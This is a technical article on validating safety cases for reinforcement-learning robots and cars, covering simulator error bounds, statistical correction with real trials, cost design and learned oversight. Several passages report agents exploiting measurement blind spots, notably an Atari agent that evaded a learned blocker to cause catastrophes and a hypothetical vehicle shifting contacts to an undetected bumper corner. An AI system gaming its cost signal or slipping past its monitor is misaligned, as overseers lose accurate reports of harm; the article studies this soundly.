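Learning makes these errors more dangerous. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. If developers then test the policy in the same simulator, they count those exploits as good driving. Testing in a second simulator, built on different physics software, would at least expose the exploits that work only in the first.

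### How much can a small error add up to?

The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds the difference between a policy's real and simulated costs. It assumes that for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 means roughly that the simulator may get one step in 1,000 wrong.

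If no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, the discounted cost from any state onwards lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. One wrong step can therefore change the future cost by at most that amount. An error in the transition after time step $t$ happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and discounting multiplies its effect by $\gamma^{t+1}$. Adding up the possible errors at every step gives

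$$|C_{\text{real}}(\pi)-C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\varepsilon\,\frac{C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the limit is 9.9, so a policy with a simulated cost of 2 could have a real cost of nearly 12. The simulated result therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within a budget of 5, even though the simulator is right 99.9% of the time.

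The formula overcounts slightly, because a simulation can go wrong for the first time only once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this, which lowers the limit from 9.9 to 9.0. They also prove that lowering it further requires more assumptions. Their worst case, restated in terms of cost, has two states. In the simulator, a robot stays in a safe state forever. In reality, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of entering a trap where every later step costs 1. The simulated cost is zero and the real cost is 9.0.

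The bound is smaller if a violation ends the episode, because the total cost then can't exceed 1. The same reasoning gives a bound of $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or about 0.1, which is still twice the limit of 0.05 in Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments on walking robots.

Most simulators will do better than the worst case, since few of their errors lead straight into a trap. Errors also matter only where the policy goes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the difference between simulated and real results as a sum over states and actions, weighted by how often the policy visits them in the real world. A simulator for a delivery vehicle that never leaves the warehouse doesn't have to model the car park accurately. Safe exploration is a harder case, because an agent that tests the edge of its safe region spends much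 of its time skidding, tilting or touching objects, and contact is one of the hardest things to simulate.

Total variation is also a poor measure for many physical simulators. If a simulator without randomness places the vehicle at 5.000 metres and the real vehicle always stops at 5.001, the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1 because they never coincide. It would still be 1 if the positions were 100 metres apart. A more useful measure would account for how far apart the outcomes are.

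### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for differences between the simulator and the physical system. Developers draw friction, mass, motor strength and other settings at random, and train the policy across thousands of the resulting simulators. If training has a cost budget, they usually require the average cost across all the simulators to stay within it.

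This average has the same weakness as an average over missions. A policy with a cost of 10 on each of nine simulated floors and 90 on a slippery tenth averages 18, which is within a budget of 20, but its cost is still 90 for a customer with the slippery floor.

Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty for uncertainty. Their theory measures error with the Wasserstein distance, which counts a one-millimetre error as much smaller than a one-metre error. If $\xi$ stands for one setting of the simulator, they prove that

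$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D_{\xi}\right],$$

where $\bar D_{\xi}$ is the average distance between the simulated and real next states along the policy's route, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the future cost. If moving the vehicle by a metre changes its future cost by at most 1, and the simulator is off by a centimetre per step, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the extra cost is at most 0.99. At the top of a staircase, however, a centimetre can decide whether the vehicle falls, so $L$ may be enormous.

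Nobody can calculate $\bar D_{\xi}$ or $L$ without real data. SPiDR therefore uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each training step, it sends the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different settings and measures how much their predictions vary. It then trains the policy on the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predicted next state, summed over its components, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. When the braking car coasts, simulators with weak and strong brakes agree. When it brakes fully for a tenth of a second, simulators with brakes of 4 and 8 m/s² differ by 0.4 m/s. The penalty therefore teaches the policy to avoid situations that it can escape only by braking hard.

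SPiDR's policies, trained only in simulation, stayed within the safety limit on two physical machines, a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and the Go1 quadruped (ten trials). Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. On the car, they also performed worse at the task because they overshot the target. On the Go1, a competing method called RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU ran with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped it.

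These results are good evidence that caution about disagreement helps, but weak evidence about how often the robot falls. For any one policy, ten trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

The theorem behind SPiDR requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error, but disagreement between simulators can't show whether it is. If none of them models the drop in battery voltage during a hard turn, they will all make the same wrong prediction and the penalty will be zero. SOOPER could correct such a mistake while learning on the real machine, but SPiDR gets no real data before deployment. As and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

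"Transfer" can mean moving a policy between simulated environments rather than from a simulator to hardware. In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in one virtual town and report a 100% success rate in another without further training. Both towns are in the CARLA simulator, so the test changed the streets but not the physics. They leave transfer to a real car for future work.

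### Using real trials to correct the simulator

A developer who has a simulator and a few real trials can use the trials to measure the simulator's bias. Each real mission needs a simulated copy with the same layout, load and starting position. Let $Y_i$ be the result of real mission $i$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the result of its copy. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulations, the estimate of the real collision rate is

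$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated collision rate, and the second is the simulator's average error on the paired missions. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its estimate equals the true rate on average, however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the paired missions and the extra simulations represent the same mix of conditions.

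Suppose that the warehouse vehicle collides on 300 of 10,000 simulated missions, or 3%. In 200 pairs of real and simulated runs of the same mission, the real vehicle collides 12 times and the simulated one 7 times. The correction is the difference, 5 in 200 or 2.5 percentage points, and adding it to the 3% gives an estimate of 5.5%. If six of the missions ended in a collision in both versions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points. The 200 real missions alone would give an estimate of 6% with a margin of 3.3 points. The developers would need about 320 real missions to reach a margin of 2.6 points without the simulator.

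The simulator's benefit depends on whether its collisions occur on the same missions as the real vehicle's. If the 7 simulated collisions had all occurred on missions that the real vehicle completed safely, the overall estimate would still be 5.5%, but the margin would grow to 4.3 points, which is wider than if the developers had ignored the simulator.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, they combined 60 paired objects with up to 700 additional simulations. The 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure, getting an equally narrow interval without simulation would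 have taken over 25% more effort on hardware. For a general-purpose policy called $\pi_0$, the figure was over 20%.

Leaving out the hardest of the four starting positions removed the benefit. The correlation between real and simulated scores for $\pi_0$ fell from 0.59 to about −0.05. The simulated scores separated hard starts from easy ones, but didn't predict which of the easy starts would go wrong. Adding thousands of simulations didn't help, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

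The proof also requires all the objects to come from the same population. In the experiment, the real objects came from a collection of about 120, while the additional simulated ones came from public libraries of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated object types with no real counterpart, but the two sets still match only approximately.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method for cars. It scales the simulator's contribution according to how well it predicts reality. With $n$ pairs, $k$ extra simulations and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is

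$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation removes only a quarter of the variance. For real drives through intersections, the correlation was 0.995 for the closest distance to another vehicle, so 138 real drives with simulated copies gave as narrow an interval as 807 real drives alone. The correlation was probably higher because the simulator had reconstructed the same scenes and the same policy drove in simulation and in reality. A new policy that takes a different path through the intersection may be harder to predict.

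On a quadruped, the correlation was 0.07 and the method had almost no benefit. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commands, which lowered the variance by 6%. They say that matching this without simulation would take 38% more real tests. But the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so 6% more would be enough. The 38% figure also seems to leave out the real trials they used to train the network.

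The margin of error can also be wrong. Badithela and colleagues found that adding simulations could make intervals from the method of Luo and colleagues miss the true average more often. The method estimates its own variance from the data, and that estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. A safety case should therefore use a method whose intervals are valid for small samples, even if they are wider.

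### What if the real trials contain no failures?

Suppose the vehicle completes 300 real missions without a collision. The simulated copies of those missions also have no collisions, and a million further simulations contain 10. The correction in the formula is zero, so the estimated collision rate is 1 in 100,000.

The real data don't support that number. The real collision rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the share of missions on which the real vehicle collides and its simulated copy doesn't. After 300 real missions without a collision, that share could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. The developers' upper limit on the real collision rate is therefore about 1%, which they could have calculated from the real missions alone. To show that the simulator misses no more than one collision in 100,000 missions, they would need about 300,000 real missions without a collision.

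A careless calculation hides this problem. All 300 differences are zero, so their sample variance is also zero. If the developers take this variance at face value, they calculate a margin of error of about 0.6 in 100,000. They would seem to have established the rate very precisely, although they had never seen the real vehicle fail.

Developers can learn more from each mission by measuring a quantity that varies each time, such as the closest distance to an obstacle, which helps show whether the simulator is realistic. But they can't tell from the average closest distance how often the distance reaches zero. Luo and colleagues say measures of rare, severe outcomes are critical for validation and leave them to future work.

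### Looking for dangerous scenes on purpose

Failures can also be too rare in simulation. If a car crashes once in 50,000 simulated journeys, most of the computing time goes into journeys without a crash.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the other cars in a simulation to create dangerous situations. It removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the algorithm concentrated on the few decisions that could lead to a crash. A vehicle under test then meets more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Feng and colleagues report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried the method with a physical car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. That setup includes the real car's brakes and delays, but it can't show how the car's sensors would perceive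 real traffic.

Developers can estimate a crash rate from such a test using importance sampling, the same correction that some recovery methods use. Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on one journey in 10,000, and the test raises this to one in 10. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test journeys include 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 20 per million journeys. Developers would need about a million ordinary journeys to expect as many of these crashes.

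The estimate depends on knowing how often cut-ins happen. If they really happen on one journey in 3,000, the crash rate is more than three times the estimate. If the simulated drivers never reverse out of a side street, the estimate leaves out crashes of that kind, however long the test runs. Accelerated testing needs fewer simulations, but it doesn't narrow the sim-to-real gap.

Later projects follow the same idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test environment to the vehicle, again with dense reinforcement learning. Topan and colleagues describe how NVIDIA alters recorded drives, for instance by changing the car's approach speed or adding a vehicle that blocks its view. These variations help find faults, but a developer who adds a hidden pedestrian to 500 recordings doesn't know how often real cars meet one, and so can't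 convert the number of collisions into a collision rate for real driving.

### Can a learned model of the world replace a simulator?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, often as video, from recent observations and a proposed action. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to write down the physics of a wet road or a soft object. It can also predict events that would not have happened.

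*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests the use of a world model to evaluate robot policies. For each of 90 matched sessions per policy, the researchers gave the model the first observation and the policy's actions, used it to generate the rest of the video, and used GPT-5 to classify the result as a success or failure. Across the six policies tested, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, and the predicted ranking of the policies was almost perfect.

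A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is useful for choosing between policies, but a safety case needs more. A model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a perfect correlation. Another model could get each policy's average right but predict success in the wrong sessions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly says that such comparisons show agreement for the policies and measures tested, but don't establish that the model is reliable for single episodes or for new kinds of policy. It adds that the judge, which decides whether a simulated episode succeeded, can also be wrong. A world model may correctly show a cup slipping from the gripper, and the judge may still count a success.

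World models are particularly weak at predicting failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies models that predict success even when the robot's actions should lead to failure, and tries to repair them by training on altered actions. Three quarters of the way through an episode, the repaired model recognised 70% of failures, up from 53%, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of successes. The test episodes were part of the training data, so results on new ones could be worse. If 10 of 100 episodes fail, a model this accurate would catch 7 of the failures and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 successes. The repair produced no statistically clear improvement in the real robot's success rate.

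An error of this kind is especially harmful in a safety case because it makes the violation rate look too low. A developer could check for it by replaying known failures in the world model. If 30 of 100 recorded collisions become near misses, the simulated collision counts need a large correction, and that correction is valid only for collisions like the recorded ones.

Topan and colleagues describe two related NVIDIA tools for driving simulation. NuRec rebuilds a recorded scene in three dimensions so that a simulated car can take a different path through it. Cosmos Transfer changes the conditions, for example by adding rain, snow or wildfire smoke. To check realism, developers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two results measures the simulator's error.

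A replay is a good check as long as the simulated car does what the real one did. Once a new policy brakes earlier or changes lane, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. There is also no recording of the same drive in wildfire smoke. Developers who want evidence about smoke need some real drives in it to compare how the sensors respond.

### What does a credibility assessment ask for?

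Vehicle rules now require developers to show that a simulator is good enough before relying on its results. According to Topan and colleagues, the relevant provisions are clause 7.2.1 of the UN regulation on automated driving systems and Annex 5 of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. They organise the evidence into five areas. The right-hand column applies each area to an invented claim about collisions during turns across traffic.

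| Area | What developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation and scope | What the simulator is for, its limits, and how serious an error would be | Turns on dry roads at up to 50 km/h; no claim about snow |
| Process and governance | Where the data came from, who did the work, and which version produced each result | Every reported collision leads back to a scenario, its settings and a software release |
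| Technical verification | The software calculates what it is meant to | Halving the time step doesn't change which turns end in a collision |
| Validation and uncertainty | Results agree with real measurements, and a safety margin covers the remaining error | Stopping distances match those on a test track to within half a metre, and the analysis adds half a metre |
| Final suitability | The simulator is fit for this particular claim | Approval covers one release and ends when the simulator changes |

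A simulator can pass verification but fail validation. If a programmer enters a friction coefficient of 0.9 for a road where the true value is 0.5, the software may solve its equations correctly and still predict that the car stops in just over half the real distance.

The assessment also has to cover the other tools in the chain, such as the software that labels objects in recordings and the software that decides whether a simulated drive contained a collision. A labelling program that regularly misses cyclists would make the car look safer around them than it is. Topan and colleagues set the failure-detection software to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and people then review what it flags. They also want developers to repeat the realism checks as the vehicle's software and the simulator change.

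Their framework describes how to measure a simulator's error but doesn't give the size of the error for NVIDIA's own simulators. An assessor would need those figures for the specific claim, along with the real drives used to calculate them. For the turns across traffic, a close match between simulated and real driving on 200 gentle turns would be weak evidence of a close match on the few in which the car has to brake hard.

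## Does the cost signal measure the harm that the safety case is about?

Even in a perfect simulator, the cost signal includes only what the cost function counts. If the function penalizes the warehouse vehicle for touching shelves but not for touching people, injuring someone adds nothing to the mission's total cost. The developers therefore have to justify each step they used to convert an injury into a number.

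### From an injury to a budget

Suppose that the safety case is about injuries to warehouse workers. Injuries are too rare to learn from, so the developers pick a hazardous event that can cause one, a measurement that detects the event, a cost for each time step and a budget. Each of these choices can leave out something that affects the risk of injury.

| Link | Invented example | What can get lost |
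|---|---|---|
| Injury to hazardous event | The vehicle hits a worker | A worker who trips while jumping out of the way |
| Hazardous event to measurement | A switch in the bumper closes | A blow from a load that sticks out past the bumper |
| Measurement to cost | 1 for every time step with the switch closed | The speed of the impact |
| Cost to budget | At most 0.05 per mission on average | Whether the cost comes from many nudges or a few serious collisions |

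If each time step of contact adds 1 to the cost, a minor collision can have a higher cost than a serious one. A vehicle that leans gently against a pallet for ten steps has a cost of 10, while one that hits a worker's ankle at full speed and bounces off has a cost of 1.

The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones for the AMLAS-RL delivery vehicle came from a HAZOP study, a structured review in which engineers ask what happens if each part of a system deviates from its intended behaviour. Imrie and colleagues report that a total of around 20 steps or more could put the carried goods at substantial risk. The limit therefore concerns damage to cargo and can't support a safety case about harm to people. Imrie and colleagues also don't specify what makes the zones unsafe, though they mention radiation and magnetism as possibilities. An assessor would need to know, because a strong magnetic field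 might ruin the goods in one step.

### What does a limit of 25 allow?

In the experiments that introduced Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues limited the cost to 25 per episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with any unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, so a policy can touch hazards in 2.5% of its steps and still satisfy the constraint. If crossing the edge of a hazard takes five steps, the policy can do it five times in every episode. Over the 10 million steps of training for the simpler robots, the limit allows 250,000 unsafe steps.

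The cost is 1 for any penalized contact, whether the robot enters a marked danger area, hits a moving object, or does both in the same step. Some contacts are not penalized. In the easier constrained version of the navigation task, each scene contains a fragile vase, and hitting it adds nothing to the cost.

These choices are reasonable for comparing algorithms, and Ray and colleagues leave the designer to choose the limit for any real use. But a developer misuses such a benchmark by citing "satisfied the safety constraint" as if it meant that the robot stayed out of danger. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) object in *ROSARL* that the large limits in common use can still allow unacceptably frequent violations.

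*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row. Unlike summed cost, it would distinguish a robot that enters a hazard 25 times for one step each from one that stays in it for 25 steps in a row. That helps if harm grows with exposure, as with heat or radiation, but a fatal collision may take only one step.

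### Would the numbers accept a crash?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tests published reward functions by comparing two outcomes. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that could be tested this way gave the crash a higher score.

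Their next test finds the crash rate at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Suppose that a completed 10 km trip scores 100, a trip with a crash halfway scores −50, and staying parked scores 0. A policy that completes a share $p$ of its trips scores on average

$$100p-50(1-p),$$

which is above zero once $p$ exceeds one third. The function therefore prefers a car that crashes on six trips in ten to a parked one. The break-even point is one crash every 10 km. To move it to one crash every 500,000 km, the developers would have to score a crash at about −5 million.

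Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. If a policy crashes constantly early in training, a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

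Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate how large the penalty has to be if a disaster ends the run:

$$\bar R=(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step, and $D$ is the longest that a run can last on average. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of disaster. A riskier policy can gain at most $D(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ in reward, so the penalty has to outweigh that gain even if the policy raises the chance of disaster by only $C$. With rewards between 0 and 1, runs of 500 steps and a $C$ of 0.01, the penalty is −50,000. The algorithm doesn't measure $C$ but starts as if it were 1, which gives a penalty of −500 here. It then relies on the agent having accidents to increase the penalty, which is a poor way to set it on a real warehouse floor.

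A cost budget avoids a fixed penalty, but developers can test it in the same way by converting it into distance. Keswani and Bhattacharyya assign a cost of 2 to a collision at any speed, whether the car hits a van or a pedestrian. Their recommended policy's average cost of 1.54 on the Waymo scenarios is therefore equivalent to 0.77 costly steps per drive. Routes in the training scenarios averaged about 130 metres, so that is roughly one costly step every 170 metres. There may be far fewer separate incidents, because one incident can last several steps.

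The recorded human drives have an average cost of 0.16, which means one costly step every 1.6 km. People do not crash or leave the road nearly that often, so some of the cost is probably an artefact, for example because the simulated traffic reacts differently than the real traffic did or the map misplaces the road's edge.

Knox and colleagues also found that all eight teams that described how they chose their weights had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. If developers tune a cost signal like this, a low cost at the end of training partly reflects the tuning, so the safety case needs another measure. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that some of the tests, such as checking whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, are impractical to do by hand in complex driving. It suggests that software for generating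 critical scenarios could be a first step towards automating them.

### How good are near misses as a substitute for crashes?

Collisions are close to the harm that a driving safety case is about, but they are rare, so developers often also count warning signs such as short time to collision and hard braking. Time to collision misses tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed, which the safety cages detected by also checking headway. Hard braking is easy to measure, but it is the right response when a child is in the car's path. If every hard stop adds to the cost, the policy may learn to brake too gently in an emergency.

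Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and found that 13 rewarded driving habits instead of outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Using near misses to estimate crashes has the same weakness as using crashes to estimate deaths, because a new policy can change the ratio between the two. In this invented comparison, the new policy changes the ratio of near misses to crashes.

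| | Near misses per 1,000 km | Share that become crashes | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| New policy | 2 | 1 in 100 | 20 |

The new policy has a fifth as many near misses and twice as many crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that near misses, by which they mean disengagements where a safety driver takes over from the automated system, track accidents in the difficult, rare cases. Knox and colleagues point out that the number of disengagements also depends on the safety driver. A nervous driver takes over more often, which may also reduce collisions.

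These are arguments rather than measurements, and how well near misses predict crashes will vary with the vehicle and the definition of a near miss. Developers who rely on near misses need to measure the share that become crashes under the policy they are releasing, because they cannot safely assume it matches the old policy's share. By the rule of three, 3,000 near misses without a crash would put the new policy's share below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

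### A distance rule for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, replaces a general idea of a near miss with a formula. For a car travelling at $v_r$ behind another at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

The rule assumes that the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

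Take two cars at 20 m/s, with illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a$, 4 m/s² for $b_{\min}$ and 8 m/s² for $b_{\max}$. The formula gives

$$10+0.25+55.1-25=40.4\ \text{metres}.$$

If the developers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the answer drops to 32 metres. If they assume it could stop instantly, the answer rises to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between covering more cases and keeping traffic moving, and they want regulators to set the values. For the same driving, a developer who chose 6 m/s² could report fewer dangerous moments than one who chose 8 m/s².

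If the policy incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which the gap is too short, it can be penalised for what other drivers do. Another driver can cut in 15 metres ahead and immediately make the gap too short. To avoid this penalty, the policy might learn to follow more closely so that no one has room to cut in. A better cost would be based on the proper response defined in RSS. The car may not exceed the permitted acceleration during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The developers could assign a cost only to steps in which the car breaks these rules.

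Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always makes the "proper response" defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. They don't claim that it will never be in an accident, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't escape if its neighbour swerves into it. RSS aims to keep the automated car from causing accidents, so a safety case about injuries also has to count injuries from accidents that other people cause.

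### What happens when a sensor misses contacts?

A simulator can calculate the cost from the true positions of everything in the scene. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added noise to the lidar, for example, the simulator still counted the collisions. A physical vehicle has to detect its own violations, and their test doesn't cover a car with noisy lidar that also fails to detect its collisions.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has a budget of 20 contacts per 1,000 missions, and its bumper misses 10% of contacts at random. When the log shows 20 contacts, about 22 actually occurred. The developers can correct for this by lowering the budget to 18.

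Real sensors tend to miss more in some places than in others. Suppose the bumper detects 95% of contacts at the front and 45% at the left rear corner, where a bracket stiffens it. If nine contacts in ten are at the front, it misses 10% overall. The learning algorithm penalises only detected contacts, so on average it penalises a rear scrape less than half as much as a front one. If cutting a corner saves time, updates that replace front scrapes with rear ones will raise the policy's score. Once all the contacts are at the rear, 20 logged contacts correspond to about 44 real ones.

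The recorded cost has not changed, but the developers' 10% correction, which was accurate for the policy they measured, is now badly wrong. This can happen without the algorithm having any information about the blind spot, as long as it tries the rear corner by chance and the recorded cost is lower there.

### An agent that found the blind spot

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, saw something similar in an Atari game. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn to play, blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, on the person's decisions, and it took over the person's job for the rest of the agent's training.

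The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting the agent's own defences in Space Invaders. The system prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The third game, Road Runner, was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but it could also raise the agent's score, because the agent then repeated part of a level on which it scored well. An early blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent began moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, so the blocker did not block the agent's moves, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with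 no oversight.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 2 in 1,000 frames to 1 in 10,000, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Anyone who evaluated the early blocker before 16 million frames would have missed the problem. A safety case that relies on a learned detector therefore needs tests of the detector on the final policy's behaviour.

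The experiments covered only catastrophes that someone could prevent at the last moment, but a person watching a car approach a wall at 25 m/s has to act well before the crash looks imminent.

Human attention is expensive, too. The time a person needs is roughly

$$\text{seconds per observation}\times\text{observations per catastrophe}\times\text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. A cautious warehouse vehicle would likewise supply few examples of what the detector has to recognise.

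### Costs that come late or almost never

Some harm appears long after the action that caused it. Suppose the vehicle clips the leg of a rack, and the rack collapses 500 time steps later at a cost of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, that cost counts as only 6.6 at the moment of the clip. If the episode ends before the collapse, the cost counts as zero.

Other harms, such as an injury on one mission in 50,000, are too rare to learn from. Developers can instead penalize an earlier, more common event, such as clipping the rack. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping any such guidance separate from the outcome people care about, and reporting both. Developers can then train the policy to avoid clipping racks, and report collapses and injuries in the safety case.

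A cost can also become rare because the policy has learned to avoid it. When Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them, their agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting, because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalty. With blocking in place, an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about 12 times in 1,000 episodes. When they stopped updating the policy, this fell to 3. Freezing a policy may therefore make it safer than its training record suggests, but continued learning in service could bring the mistake back.

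### Can people supply the cost?

When nobody can write a formula for danger, a human supervisor can provide the cost signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the agent a negative reward whenever a person takes over. This cost measures how alarmed the supervisor is. If the supervisor gets tired or starts to trust the robot, takeovers become rarer and the cost falls, even if the robot drives no better. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and keeps human takeover as a backstop. This demands less of the supervisor's attention, but the developers would have to check the second agent for blind spots like the one in Road Runner.

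Inverse constrained learning infers the constraint from demonstrations by finding where skilled drivers give up reward for no visible reason. If warehouse drivers always take the long way round the loading bay, the algorithm may infer that the bay is dangerous, even if it was just locked during their shifts. The demonstrations also contain no information about hazards that the drivers never had a reason to approach. Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned constraints such as "do not strike a human" may carry over to new tasks more easily than learned rewards.

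Chen and colleagues, whose log-barrier method keeps every policy within its constraints, get the cost from yes-or-no judgments. Several people look at the same run and say whether it is acceptable. An assumed formula, the link function, converts the share $p$ who say yes into a safety margin. With the most common choice, the margin is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a run that 73% accept has a margin of about 1, and one that half accept is exactly at the limit.

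Suppose a run is slightly unsafe, with a true margin of −0.2. Careful judges would accept it 45% of the time. If 15% of the judges approve everything without looking, the share rises to 53%, and the formula gives a margin of +0.13. More judges of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. The pessimistic estimates in Chen and colleagues' method protect against too few judgments but not against a wrong link function. The method's guarantee also concerns what people perceive, and judges who watch a video of a robot can't see that its brakes are overheating.

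### Checking the signal against something else

The simplest remedy is to measure the outcome separately from the signal that trained the policy. For the warehouse vehicle, the developers could review ceiling-camera footage, inspect the shelves for damage and read the first-aid book. They should keep these records out of training. If they penalise whatever the cameras detect, the policy may drift towards places the cameras can't see, and they will need another independent measure.

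Using several proxies also helps, because one may detect a policy that exploits a gap in another. Each proxy needs its own limit, so that a policy can't offset a higher cost on one with a lower cost on another. Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but its standard experiments combine them, so a policy can make up for more collisions with moving objects by spending less time in danger areas. Proxies that depend on the same sensor add little, since a dirty lidar could corrupt both the time to collision and the RSS distance.

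An audit can estimate how many contacts a detector misses. Suppose that over the same test missions the bumper records 80 contacts and people reviewing the footage find 60, of which 48 appear in both lists. The bumper thus caught 48 of the 60 contacts that the reviewers found, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all contacts, its 80 records imply a total of

$$\frac{80\times60}{48}=100 .$$

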